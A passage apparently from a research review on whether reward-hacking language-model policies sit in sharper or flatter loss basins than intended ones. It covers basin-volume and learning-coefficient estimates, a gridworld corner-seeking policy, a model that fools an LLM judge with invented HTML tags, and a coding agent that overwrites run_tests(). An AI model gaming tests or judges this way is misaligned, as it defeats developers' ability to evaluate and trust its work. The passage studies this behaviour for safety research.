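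Some real basins have infinite volume. In the digit classifier that Scherlis and Belrose studied, the test images never use several of the pixels, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by how likely the network's random initialization was to produce it, which turns the volume into a probability. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves almost identically (a KL divergence of less than 0.01 nats) at about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million.

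This weighting penalises networks with large weights, so a policy trained for longer could get a smaller volume just because its weights have grown. For a fine-tuned policy, centring the weighting on the model before fine-tuning would be more natural.

Scherlis and Belrose tested networks with 4,810, 3.4 million and 31 million weights, and nobody appears to have used the method on a larger model since. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, applied the version without preconditioning to image classifiers and toy problems. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) covers large models but defines a basin differently. It adds random noise to the weights and puts a statistical lower bound on the average task score, which measures how much noise a model tolerates rather than its basin's volume.

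A lack of compute does not explain why nobody has measured a larger model. Scherlis and Belrose measured the KL divergence of Pythia 31M on only 10,926 tokens. With 100 directions and 20 search steps for each, the model would process about 22 million tokens. A model with seven billion weights could process that many in well under an hour on one modern GPU.

Fan and colleagues also measured basins using the loss on a small set of labelled images. Networks trained on more images had smaller basins by this measure than networks trained on the small set alone, yet they classified new images far better. Their basins were plausibly smaller because fitting the additional images leaves less freedom in the weights. An intended policy may likewise meet requirements that the proxy reward does not check, so its basin could be smaller than a hack's.

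### How much the threshold matters

In a bowl-shaped basin, doubling the threshold multiplies every half-width by √2 and so multiplies the volume by 2 to the power n/2, where n is the number of weights. Scherlis and Belrose found roughly this relationship in Pythia 31M. For a model with 31 million weights, doubling the threshold increases the volume by about 4.7 million orders of magnitude, and a 1% error in the threshold changes it by about 67,000 orders of magnitude.

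Such figures sound more dramatic than they are, because almost any number becomes enormous or tiny when raised to the power of 31 million. A gap of a million orders of magnitude between two policies would mean one basin is about 8% wider in each direction on average. The average width is easier to interpret than the volume. A comparison of policies should report it at several thresholds, because one basin might be narrower than the other close to the policy but wider further out.

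Fan and colleagues found that their rankings of networks were generally robust to the choice of threshold, and that the same trends appeared with 50 directions instead of 500. They argue that the method's errors do not matter when they are smaller than the differences between basins. That is reasonable for their networks, but nobody knows whether the basins of hacking and intended policies differ by more than the errors.

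The usable range of thresholds is also limited. In the image classifier with 3.4 million weights, rounding errors disrupted the search for the edge at a threshold of 0.000001 nats. At high thresholds (about 10 nats in Pythia 31M), the preconditioner began to give lower estimates than unstretched directions did.

Thermodynamic integration, a slower method, could show how far the estimates fall short. As Casiulis and Martiniani describe it, a random walker moves inside the basin while a spring ties it to the centre. A stiff spring keeps the walker in a small region whose volume is easy to calculate. Repeating the walk with weaker and weaker springs and adding up the changes gives the volume of the whole basin. Scherlis and Belrose suggest using this method to check their own. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly replaces uniform random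 directions with adaptive sampling, because only a small set of directions may keep the loss low at a given distance.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how fast a basin's volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero, so its definition does not depend on any one threshold. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through the volume V(c) of the basin with tolerance c. When c is small,

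V(c) ≈ k · c^λ

where k is a constant and λ is the LLC. In some cases the formula has an additional logarithmic factor.

For a network with two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the LLC λ is 1, so making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller makes the area 10,000 times smaller. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes, λ is ¼ and the area becomes only 10 times smaller. The lower the LLC, the more slowly the basin shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Lau and colleagues interpret a lower LLC as a simpler solution, because specifying weights that are good enough takes less information.

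An ordinary bowl in n dimensions has an LLC of n/2, whatever its eigenvalues. The thin ellipse and the circle therefore both have an LLC of 1, even though one has four times the area of the other. The LLC detects directions that are level, or almost level at the bottom, but not differences in width between ordinary bowls. If the basins of hacking policies are the same kind of bowl as those of intended policies, only narrower, the LLC will not show the difference.

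The rescaling objection does not apply to the LLC. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates leave it unchanged. Furman and Lau (2024) confirmed in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that rescaling also leaves their estimates unchanged, provided that the sampling method accounts for the scale of the weights. In the earlier example with loss (ab − 1)², the two solutions whose sharpness differed by a factor of 50 both have an LLC of ½.

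To estimate the LLC, researchers draw many settings of the weights w from around the trained weights w*, with probabilities proportional to

exp{ −B · L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² }

Here L is the loss, B determines how strongly the sample favours low loss, and γ determines how strongly it favours weights near w*. The estimate is

λ ≈ B × [average of L(w) − L(w*)]

This works because each curved direction adds about 1/(2B) to the average rise in loss, while a flat direction adds nothing. Multiplying the total rise by B therefore gives about n/2 for n curved directions.

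Researchers usually draw the sample with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles training with added noise. Each step uses the gradient from a small batch of data to move the weights towards lower loss, pulls them slightly back towards w* and adds a random change. Lau and colleagues tested the resulting estimates on deep linear networks, whose learning coefficients can be calculated exactly, and found good agreement in networks of up to 100 million weights. In a small nonlinear network, Furman and Lau got almost the same estimates with this method as with a slower one that uses the whole dataset at every step.

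### Tuning, and the largest models so far

The sampler needs careful tuning, and Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the weights may not spread out enough and the estimate is too low, while too large a step causes numerical errors that push the estimate up or make the run fail. The loss also has to stop rising before averaging begins, so for their linear networks they ran 10,000 to 50,000 steps and discarded the first 90%. The estimate can be negative if the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than w*. Raising γ prevents this, but too high a value hides the shape of the basin. Settings that work for one size of model may not work for another.

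Choosing B is also difficult. The theory recommends a value that depends on dataset size, but *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that researchers often use other values because the sampler then behaves better. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a higher B keeps the sample closer to w* and reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier. The bias falls only in proportion to 1/log B, so halving it requires squaring B, for example from 30 to 900.

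*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), from the research group Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, reports LLC estimates for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. These appear to be the largest models with published estimates. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a single GPU, with four runs of 100 steps each. Estimating the LLC for both members of a matched pair of that size would therefore take about seven hours, plus tuning.

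These numbers are probably not LLCs in the strict sense. They are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, and Urdshals and colleagues list such unrealistic values among the method's serious problems. They used B = 30, at which an estimate of 100 corresponds to an average rise in loss of about 3.3, enough to make the typical probability of the correct token about 27 times lower. That is far from the limit in which the LLC is defined, where the tolerated rise in loss goes to zero.

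The two methods also give different results for how volume depends on the threshold. For Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose found an exponent of about 15.5 million, at least ten thousand times the estimates of Urdshals and colleagues. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the difference arises because they used KL divergence instead of the training loss, or because their weighting cuts off flat directions.

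The estimates may still be useful for comparing similar models. Urdshals and colleagues rounded model weights increasingly coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Across a large range of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), the precision needed to stay within that limit rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC. This is encouraging, but both quantities generally rise during training, which alone would make them correlated. They also compared checkpoints of only one model, using the same sampler settings. A matched pair of policies nearly meets these conditions, but if the two basins have different shapes, a step size that suits one policy may be wrong for the other.

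### From loss to return

A basin defined by proxy return has an edge even when the policy's return is perfect and its Hessian is therefore zero, but finding that edge can take many rollouts. Checking for a drop of 0.01 takes 20,000 rollouts, so searching 100 directions with 20 steps each takes 40 million in total. With a tolerance of 0.1, each check needs about 200 rollouts and the whole search about 400,000, which is feasible for short tasks.

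Random variation between rollouts also undermines the lower bound. The largest distance r dominates the average of rⁿ, so the estimate tends to reflect whichever direction looked most robust by chance. In a model with 31 million weights, overestimating r by 1% adds about 134,000 orders of magnitude to the estimated volume.

A threshold on KL divergence needs no new rollouts. Researchers can store rollouts from the original policy, run the altered policy on the same text and compare the two policies' probabilities at every token. They then sum the divergences within each rollout and average over many rollouts to get the KL divergence between the policies' behaviour over whole rollouts. The environment's responses cancel out because they depend only on the actions.

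However, the size of a policy's KL neighbourhood measures how specific its behaviour is, not how robust its reward is. If a coding agent solves its task as intended, a weight change that alters its choice of variable names could take it outside the KL threshold while its return stays at 1. A policy that assigns probability close to 1 to every choice it makes can have a large KL neighbourhood whether or not it hacks, because small weight changes barely move those probabilities.

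A strict enough KL threshold limits how much the return can change. If the divergence over a whole rollout is at most 0.01 nats, the probability of passing the tests can change by at most √(0.01/2), or about 0.07, so the KL neighbourhood lies inside the basin with a return tolerance of 0.07. If the threshold is instead 0.01 nats per token, a rollout of 1,000 tokens can diverge by 10 nats, at which point the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Even with the strict threshold, the return basin may be far larger than the KL neighbourhood, so the policy with the smaller neighbourhood could have the larger basin.

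*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the LLC to policies. They replaced the loss with regret, the best achievable return minus the policy's return. In their theory, they estimate regret at new weights by importance sampling from stored rollouts, which stops working for long texts. They tested the theory on a small grid where an agent looks for cheese, and the LLC rose as the policies improved. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate a policy's return exactly, which is impossible for a coding agent.

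Their theory gives the LLC a direct meaning for a matched pair. It describes an idealized Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates it after each rollout. After N rollouts, the learner favours the basin with the lower value of

N × regret + λ log N

If two policies have the same regret, only λ determines which one the learner favours. If the hacking policy's λ is lower by 10, the learner favours it by a factor of roughly 10⁶⁰ after a million rollouts. The proof assumes that no rollout can earn more than the best policy would expect from the same starting point, which rules out many tasks that involve luck. It is also unknown exactly how this learner relates to real training.

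Fresh rollouts could replace importance sampling, but the number needed depends greatly on the settings. The estimate for the largest Pythia model used 400 steps with 32 text sequences each, which would mean 12,800 rollouts. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used eight runs of 4,000 steps with 1,024 examples per step, which would mean about 33 million. A group that trains language models with reinforcement learning could easily generate 12,800 rollouts, but gradients of a return are noisy, and 32 rollouts per step would probably be too few.

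### Measuring only the adapter weights

Measuring fewer weights reduces many of these problems. Researchers can measure only the weights of a LoRA adapter and hold the rest of the model fixed. Urdshals and colleagues cite earlier work in which adjusting only 200 parameters of a language model with 335 million weights reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. In 200 dimensions, doubling the threshold changes the volume of a bowl by 30 orders of magnitude instead of millions of orders, and the full Hessian has only 40,000 entries. Ordinary adapters often have millions of weights, so they help less.

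Measuring only the adapter weights can give a different answer, because a large basin can have a narrow cross-section. Suppose only the weight along the steep direction of the thin ellipse can change. The first policy's basin then extends 0.02 either way and the second's extends 0.1, so the basin with four times the area appears one-fifth as wide. Comparing basins in the adapter weights alone therefore cannot establish whether hacks are narrow in the full parameter space. It is the right comparison for predicting a training run that changes only the adapter, since such a run stays within that cross-section.

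The LLC can also be computed for part of a network, such as a single layer, with the other weights held fixed. Researchers have used this version to track how parts of language models specialize during training. Elliott and colleagues suggest applying it to policies, where it might reveal internal changes that are not visible in behaviour. For instance, it could show whether a hack and an intended solution differ in only a few layers.

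Both policies need to be measured in the same cross-section, and two separately trained LoRA adapters do not guarantee that. Each adapter multiplies two small matrices, so the effect of changing one matrix depends on the values in the other. Multiplying one matrix by 10 and dividing the other by 10 also leaves the policy unchanged, so the rescaling objection applies again. Training both policies within the same few hundred directions, fixed in advance, would avoid both problems, provided that training can reach both hacking and intended solutions there.

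## The few geometric measurements that exist

No published study appears to compare the basins of hacking and intended policies at similar return. The closest studies each lack a different part of that comparison, and their results differ. Experiments on language models suggest that hacks are sharp, while estimates from a small gridworld suggest that unintended policies can have larger basins than intended ones.

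### From a flat optimum to an accurate reward

Ackermann and colleagues make the most developed argument that hacks are sharp. Their argument concerns reward models that learn from comparisons between pairs of answers. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers one answer to another with probability σ(d), where d is the first answer's true reward minus the second's and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the difference is 2, people prefer the better answer 88% of the time. A proxy reward with the wrong differences predicts the wrong probabilities, and its excess loss measures how much worse its predictions are than the true reward's.

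The argument has three steps:

1. Penalising the size of the gradient during training, a method called gradient regularization, steers the policy towards flat maxima, where small changes to the weights barely lower the return.
2. At a flat maximum, small changes to the policy's actions barely lower the return either. The policy therefore seldom produces "sharp pairs", which are similar actions with very different proxy rewards.
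3. If the true reward varies smoothly, the proxy must be wrong about every sharp pair. A policy that produces many of them is one that the proxy scores inaccurately.

The first step relies on earlier work in supervised learning. The second builds on a theorem from *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025). That theorem requires the return to stay exactly constant within some distance of the trained weights, while Ackermann and colleagues let it fall by a small amount, L̂. They assume a Gaussian policy, in which the network chooses an average action and adds random noise Z of a fixed typical size. Changing the weights shifts the average action, so if the return falls only slightly when the weights change, it also falls only slightly under the resulting shifts in action.

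They also assume that the slope of the proxy reward changes by at most β for each unit of change in the action. Its slope at the average action can then be no more than

G = L̂/D + βD/2 + β · E‖Z‖

where D is the largest shift that the policy tolerates and E‖Z‖ is the average size of the noise. Suppose that actions are single numbers, the noise has an average size of 1, L̂ = 0.1, D = 0.5 and β = 0.4. Then G is 0.7. Let a sharp pair be two actions at most 1 apart whose proxy rewards differ by more than 2. At least one of them must lie more than (2 − 0.7)/0.4 = 3.25 from the average, so at most about 2% of pairs can be sharp.

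The third step puts a lower limit on the proxy's error:

excess loss ≥ 2 · [σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² · P

Here δ is the largest distance between the actions in a sharp pair, K is the smallest gap between their proxy rewards, L is the fastest rate at which the true reward can change, and P is the share of pairs that are sharp. In the example, if L is 0.5, a less robust policy with 20% sharp pairs has an excess loss of at least 0.027.

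This reasoning shows that flatness limits sharp pairs and that sharp pairs imply errors. It does not show that hacks are sharp, because a proxy can also be wrong without any sharp pairs. For example, Elliott and colleagues cite evidence that reward models can learn to prefer lists. A policy that puts every answer in a list would keep its bonus after small changes to the wording, so the hack would be flat. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only errors from sharp maxima, although they know of no proxy reward with flat but incorrect maxima.

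The second step is also weak because the proof gives an upper limit on D but no lower one, so a policy with a wide basin might still tolerate only tiny changes to its actions. As D shrinks, G grows without limit and the guarantee becomes useless. Applying the argument to language models also requires a measure of distance between answers. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using the model's internal representations, which would place answers with similar meanings close together.

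### Sharpness during one training run

Ackermann and colleagues tracked the sharpness of a real policy while they trained Pythia 1B, a language model with a billion weights, to summarize Reddit posts. A larger reward model replaced human judgement and supplied the preferences used to train the proxy reward model, so the researchers could calculate how accurately the proxy scored the policy's summaries at any point in training.

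At each checkpoint, they made 32 random changes to the weights and recorded the largest drop in return:

S = max over i = 1, …, 32 of [ J(θ) − J(θ + εᵢ) ]

Training included a KL penalty whose reference model was periodically replaced with the current policy. After each replacement, the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the proxy's loss all fell.

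The later part of each cycle is the best evidence so far for a link between sharpness and a faulty reward. The checkpoints there come from the same run and have similar returns, but the proxy scores the flatter ones more accurately. However, Ackermann and colleagues did not deliberately match returns or sort the checkpoints into hacking and intended policies. Anything else that changes steadily during a cycle could explain the pattern. For example, a policy that grows more confident varies its answers less, which tends to reduce both the slope and the curvature of its return.

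Like sharpness in general, the measure depends on both slope and curvature away from a peak, so it could fall along with the gradient norm even if the curvature stayed the same.

Sampling error also inflates the result, because the largest of 32 noisy estimates is usually one that chance has pushed up. If each estimated drop has a standard error of 0.01, a perfectly flat policy will appear to have a sharpness of about 0.02. And 32 random directions in a space of a billion dimensions will probably miss the steepest ones, where Sullivan and colleagues found most of their cliffs.

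### Gradient norm as a model starts to hack

Ackermann and colleagues also produced clear reward hacking. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another language model, given the correct answer, acted as the judge and rated each response for correctness from 1 to 5. Without regularization, a model with half a billion weights soon learned to fool the judge by adding large numbers of brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while the model's accuracy peaked early. The gradient norm began to rise at about the time the hacking started.

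Adding the gradient penalty prevented this and gave much better final accuracy on the test problems:

| Reward | Model size (weights) | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
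| Rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Without regularization, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9%, far below where it started, so hacking had almost destroyed its ability to answer correctly. The gradient penalty also raised accuracy by three to four points with the rule-based check, which is much harder to fool than the judge. Some of the penalty's benefit therefore has little to do with preventing hacking, although preventing hacking probably does explain the far larger gains with the judge.

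These results are more informative about training than about basins. In this experiment, Ackermann and colleagues tracked the gradient norm but not the sharpness. A large gradient only means that the return changes quickly with the parameters near the current policy, and at a peak the gradient is zero however narrow the peak is. In the summarization run, the gradient norm also jumped whenever the reward began to climb, so a rise may be a sign of rapid learning, whether the model is learning the task or a hack.

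It is also uncertain whether the penalty works by flattening the return. To calculate the penalty, the algorithm shifts the weights slightly and computes a second gradient. A faithful calculation would generate new answers at the shifted weights, but Ackermann and colleagues reused the old ones to save compute. In a test on the summarization task, reusing answers gave a best win rate of 58.4% against the reference summaries, compared with 53.0% for generating new ones. They attribute the difference to the extra noise in fresh samples, which is plausible, and they ran each setting only once. Still, the version that most directly penalises the slope of the return performed worse.

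The runs with the judge nearly provide the missing pair. One model hacks and the other mostly does the task, but both started from the same weights and trained on the same problems with the same judge. However, the judge gave the hacking model much higher scores, so their returns differ, and the regularized runs also used a higher learning rate. Even an unmatched comparison of their sharpness would have been informative and taken little compute. In the same group's experiments on harder mathematics problems, generating a batch of answers took 7.4 seconds on eight GPUs. At that speed, testing a policy with its original weights and with 32 altered versions of them would take about four minutes.

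### Simple policies that seek the corner

The gridworld of Elliott and colleagues provides the best evidence against the idea that unintended policies occupy small basins. A mouse and a piece of cheese are placed in different cells of a walled grid with 121 open cells. The mouse earns 1 if it reaches the cheese on its first move, and each additional move multiplies the reward by a discount factor. The factor is 0.98 in the main experiment, so cheese ten moves away is worth about 0.83. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and can be anywhere in the others.

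Training typically goes through three stages. At first the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. Then it takes a shortest path to the corner, eating the cheese if it lies on the way. Finally, it takes a shortest path to the cheese. The transitions are abrupt and follow long periods in which the policy hardly changes.

Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC in 25 training runs. A lower LLC means that a basin shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens. The LLC averaged about 28 and 126 in the two stages where the policy sought a corner and about 329 in the stage where it sought the cheese, with standard deviations of about 6, 47 and 85. Both corner-seeking policies were therefore much simpler than the cheese-seeking policy. If the designers wanted a mouse that finds cheese, the misaligned policies' basins shrink more slowly than the intended policy's.

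Seeking the corner is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a policy learns a goal that only partly coincides with the intended one. The reward in this gridworld has no flaw to exploit. A hacking policy earns the reward, but a mouse that goes to the corner gets nothing when the cheese is not on its path. The gridworld policies therefore differ in regret, and some of the difference in LLC may just reflect the complexity needed to earn more reward.

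That difference also determines how long the simpler policy can survive. In the theory, the idealized Bayesian learner switches from a simple policy to a better but more complex one after about n rollouts, where

n / log n = (difference in LLC) / (difference in regret)

The LLCs of the last two stages differ by about 203. If their regrets differed by 0.1, the learner would switch after about 20,000 rollouts, and if by 0.01, after about 250,000. If their regrets were equal, it would never switch, because the LLC alone would determine which policy it favors, as *Patterning* (2026) also explains. So a hack that is simpler than the intended solution and earns the same reward would be more persistent than the corner-seeking policies, because further training on that reward would not replace it.

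Elliott and colleagues expect simplicity to encourage hacking in language models too. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better, because that pattern is simpler than a full account of quality and fits the preference data nearly as well. Reinforcement learning then amplifies the error. If they are right, hacks should tend to have low LLCs, whereas Ackermann and colleagues expect hacks to be sharp. Both expectations could hold for the same policy, because a basin can be flat in many directions and very steep in a few.

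The LLC estimates also assume that a policy is at a local minimum of regret, but training eventually left both corner-seeking stages. If the sampler found nearby weights with lower regret, the estimates for those stages would be too low, which would exaggerate the contrast. The LLC fell gradually late in the final stage, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Policies that behave alike can therefore have different LLCs, so a fair comparison would need policies that had trained for equally long after learning their behaviour.

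The spread between runs indicates roughly how large a study would need to be. With 25 hacking and 25 intended policies, and an average LLC near 329 with a standard deviation of 85 in each group, a difference of less than about 48 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Training 50 small networks is easy, but in an environment too large to calculate regret exactly, rollout noise would add to this spread.

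If the cheese in the same gridworld were always in the corner, the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies would have the same regret. Elliott and colleagues cite earlier work in which training under those conditions produced a mouse that sought the corner even when the cheese was later placed elsewhere. The theory would predict this if the corner-seeking policy is simpler. The behavior would still be misgeneralization, but a difference between the two policies' LLCs would no longer reflect a difference in reward.

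### Flatness in policies that do not hack

Other researchers have measured the flatness of policies without studying hacking. Lee and Yoon trained three simulated robots to move using PPO, a standard algorithm, with and without SAM, the flatness-seeking method described earlier. SAM reduced the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian from about 15,200 to 276 for the HalfCheetah robot, from 7,240 to 272 for Walker2d and from 131 to 81 for Hopper. A second measure, the average effect of random noise in the weights, also fell for all three robots.

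The flatter policies were also more robust. When Lee and Yoon added moderate random noise to HalfCheetah's actions, the ordinary policy's average return fell from 4,758 to 1,469, while the SAM policy's fell from 6,523 to 4,949. The SAM policies were also more robust to most changes in the robots' weight and the friction of the ground. They had higher returns before any disturbance, so the comparison did not match policies on return. Since the policies with higher returns were flatter here, a higher return need not make a policy look sharper.

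Lee and Yoon also added random errors to the rewards during training, and the SAM policies again lost less. This is a poor substitute for a test of hacking, because a policy can exploit a reward model that always overrates certain answers but not errors that average out to zero.

One of the paper's simpler examples shows that an intended policy can be sharp. An agent has to reach a goal, and the shortest route passes through a narrow gap between two obstacles. The PPO agent tends to take the gap, where a small error can cause a collision, while the SAM agent keeps a safer distance. Both agents are doing the task, and sharpness here reflects a risky route, so using sharpness to detect hacks would wrongly flag the PPO agent.

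Kim and colleagues made a similar measurement on a language model. They trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights using GRPO, with and without SAM, and then added random noise to the weights. The noise raised the loss by an average of 0.4434 in the model trained without SAM, about seven times as much as the 0.0598 in the model trained with it. Yet models trained in these two ways had nearly equal accuracy on five sets of problems, averaging 15.6% and 15.2% with one attempt per problem.

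This is close to the missing comparison, since the two policies share the same starting model and the same data and reach nearly the same accuracy. But their training methods differ, and Kim and colleagues did not examine whether either policy hacks. If a change of training method alone can make one policy seven times as sensitive as another, a similar gap between a hacking policy and an intended one would mean little unless both had been trained the same way.

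The measurement took little compute because it used stored answers, six for each of 32 prompts. But as with KL thresholds, the loss on stored answers can rise while the return stays the same. Stored answers would be enough for a first look at whether hacks and intended solutions differ greatly, but any difference would need checking with fresh rollouts.

### Sharpness of the reward around an image

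Kim and Sim did study hacking, but they measured the sharpness of the reward model, HPSv2, rather than that of the policy, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They moved each generated image a short distance ρ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest:

S = average of [ r(x) − r(x − ρ · ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖) ]

Here x is an image, r is its reward, and ∇r(x) points in the direction in which the reward rises fastest. The reward model stayed the same throughout, so changes in S show that the generator moved into regions where that model is more or less sensitive.

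The strong correlations between sharpness and poorer images come from measurements taken over the course of training. If hacking and sharpness both increase as training goes on, they will be correlated even if neither affects the other. A stronger test would compare several generators at the same HPSv2 score to see whether those in sharper regions produce worse images.

A sharp reward around an image also need not mean a narrow basin around the generator. A small weight change alters the reward by roughly the change in the image multiplied by the reward's sensitivity to that change. Suppose the reward changes by 10 per unit of change in a hacked image and by 1 per unit of change in an ordinary image. If a unit change in the weights moves the hacked image by 0.01 and the ordinary one by 0.5, the hacking generator's return changes by 0.1 and the ordinary generator's by 0.5. The hack is then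 ten times as sharp in image space but a fifth as sharp in parameter space.

Kim and Sim's training method does perturb the generator's weights. At each step, it finds small changes to the weights and the image that would lower the reward, then trains the generator to raise the reward with both changes applied. On one set of prompts, an existing method, AlignProp, raised the HPSv2 score from 23.57 to 24.93, but the score from PickScore, another reward model, fell from 20.55 to 20.21. Adding Kim and Sim's method raised the two scores to 32.02 and 21.53. Perturbing only the weights also reduced hacking, which is indirect evidence that flatness in parameter space matters. But Kim and Sim used the weight changes only for training and did not compare the basins of the finished generators, whose proxy returns were in any case far apart.

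### A flat path from racing to hacking

The boat race of Huang and colleagues remains the closest to a matched pair, because three of their policies changed from racing to hacking at nearly constant proxy return. Their method, Hessian Null Space Continuation, repeats a short cycle:

1. Find the directions in parameter space with almost no curvature. A direction qualifies if its eigenvalue is below a set fraction of the largest one, between one in a thousand and one in ten million.
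2. Take a small step along those directions.
3. Correct any drift with a few steps of ordinary gradient descent.
4. If the drift is still too large, recalculate the flat directions at the new position.

The method steers the walk towards a chosen property by taking the gradient of that property and multiplying each component by 1/(1 + λ/μ), where λ is the curvature in that direction and μ is the threshold for flatness. If μ is 0.001, a component in a direction with curvature 0.00001 keeps 99% of its size, and one in a direction with curvature 1 keeps 0.1%. The walk can therefore change the policy's behaviour considerably while avoiding directions that would quickly alter its return.

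The method has to calculate curvature, so it already provides most of what is needed to compare basins. Measuring the spectrum at the start and end of each successful walk would give three pairs of policies with the same architecture and similar returns. The width of the region could well change during a walk. In a separate experiment on small networks that store memories, Huang and colleagues moved along flat directions to networks that still did the task. One of these was less robust than the original when they disturbed its internal state.

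Three pairs from a toy race would be weak evidence, and the method would bias the comparison. A walk that keeps to flat directions can find only hacks with a nearly level path to an intended policy, so it would miss any on isolated peaks. The hacks it finds also did not come from training. To learn whether ordinary reinforcement learning tends to end up in wide or narrow hacks, researchers would have to measure policies that learned to hack during training.

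## Why matched hacking and intended policies are scarce

Anyone with four GPUs can use public code to train a hacking policy and a non-hacking policy from the same language model within a day. However, the two policies seldom earn the same return, because the hard problems that lead a model to hack also make hacking more rewarding than attempting the intended solution.

### What counts as a matched pair

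A matched pair consists of a hacking policy and an intended policy that meet four conditions:

1. **Same architecture and same trainable weights.** Otherwise the two basins lie in different spaces, and comparing their volumes means nothing.
2. **Same training.** Both policies start from the same weights and go through the same data, algorithm, settings and number of steps. Only the random seed differs. This rules out gaps that come from the recipe, such as the sevenfold gap in sensitivity between models trained with and without SAM.
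3. **Same proxy return**, within a stated margin such as 0.02, on the same tasks and under the same proxy reward. This rules out gaps that only reflect how far each policy has been optimized.
4. **Opposite behaviour.** Hacks make up nearly all of one policy's rewarded rollouts, say 95%, and at most 5% of the other's. This rules out mixtures.

Strictly, the second condition requires that both policies train on the same flawed reward and that chance alone determines which one hacks. Researchers usually relax it by closing the loophole for one policy. That policy never trains on the flawed reward, so it may not be at a peak of the proxy return used to compare the two.

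### Why the returns have to match

Suppose the hacking policy earns the reward with probability 0.95 and the intended policy with probability 0.60. Let s measure how well a policy has mastered its strategy, and let its probability of earning the reward be 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The same formula applies to both policies, so neither strategy is more fragile. The hacking policy has mastered its strategy better, with s at about 2.94 compared with 0.41 for the intended policy.

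If the weights change so that s falls by 0.5 in both policies, the intended policy's return drops from 0.60 to 0.48, and the hacking policy's from 0.95 to 0.92. The intended policy looks four times as sharp, but the difference would have vanished if it had trained until it also earned 0.95.

The bias can also run the other way. If a change to the weights makes one in ten successful rollouts fail, whatever the strategy, the hacking policy loses 0.095 and the intended policy 0.06. The hack then looks about 1.6 times as sharp as the intended policy. Researchers cannot tell which way to correct unless they know which description fits real policies better.

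Unequal returns also weaken the case for measuring volume. Scherlis and Belrose apply one version of the volume hypothesis only to regions with similarly low training loss. When the losses differ, a well-tuned optimizer eventually reaches the lower-loss region, however small it is.

### Hacks usually earn more

The clearest figures come from a coding environment introduced in *Steering RL Training*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, attempts programming problems from the website LeetCode. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will check the solution. If the model writes its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one. Passing the tests earns 3 points and correct formatting another 0.5.

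Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used an extended version of this environment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Their model was solving about 35% of the problems when hacking began. An honest attempt therefore scored about 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points on average, while a hack that always works scores 3.5.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained models on similar problems where a hack and a correct solution earn the same reward, so any difference in return comes from how often each strategy succeeds. On problems that a model always solves, the returns would match, but training would then do little to reinforce hacking. GRPO, the algorithm used in all three studies, scores each rollout relative to others on the same problem, so a hack gains no advantage where every honest attempt succeeds.

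Experiments support this. *Steering RL Training* reports that the problems had to be fairly difficult for hacking to appear within a reasonable number of steps. Wong and colleagues ran ten training runs on hard problems, 20% of which the model could solve at the start, and all ten runs ended up hacking. On an easier set, 49% of which the model could solve at the start, six out of ten runs did.

A hack does not have to earn a higher reward than the intended behavior, though. In another of Wong and colleagues' environments, a model answers medical questions from patients who suggest a diagnosis, which is right half the time. The reward is 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. The model learned to side with patients even though correct answers would have earned more. A policy that always agreed with the patient would average 0.75, the same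 as an intended policy that is right three-quarters of the time and earns nothing otherwise. An environment like this could yield pairs of hacking and intended policies with equal returns.

### Runs that all end the same way

Most recipes produce only hacking policies or only intended ones. Every run in *Steering RL Training* with the loophole open and no countermeasures found the hack, usually within 80 to 100 steps. By contrast, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained eight open models on arithmetic puzzles where a model can also edit the puzzle or its test. Only two of them learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, and the rest got better at the puzzles.

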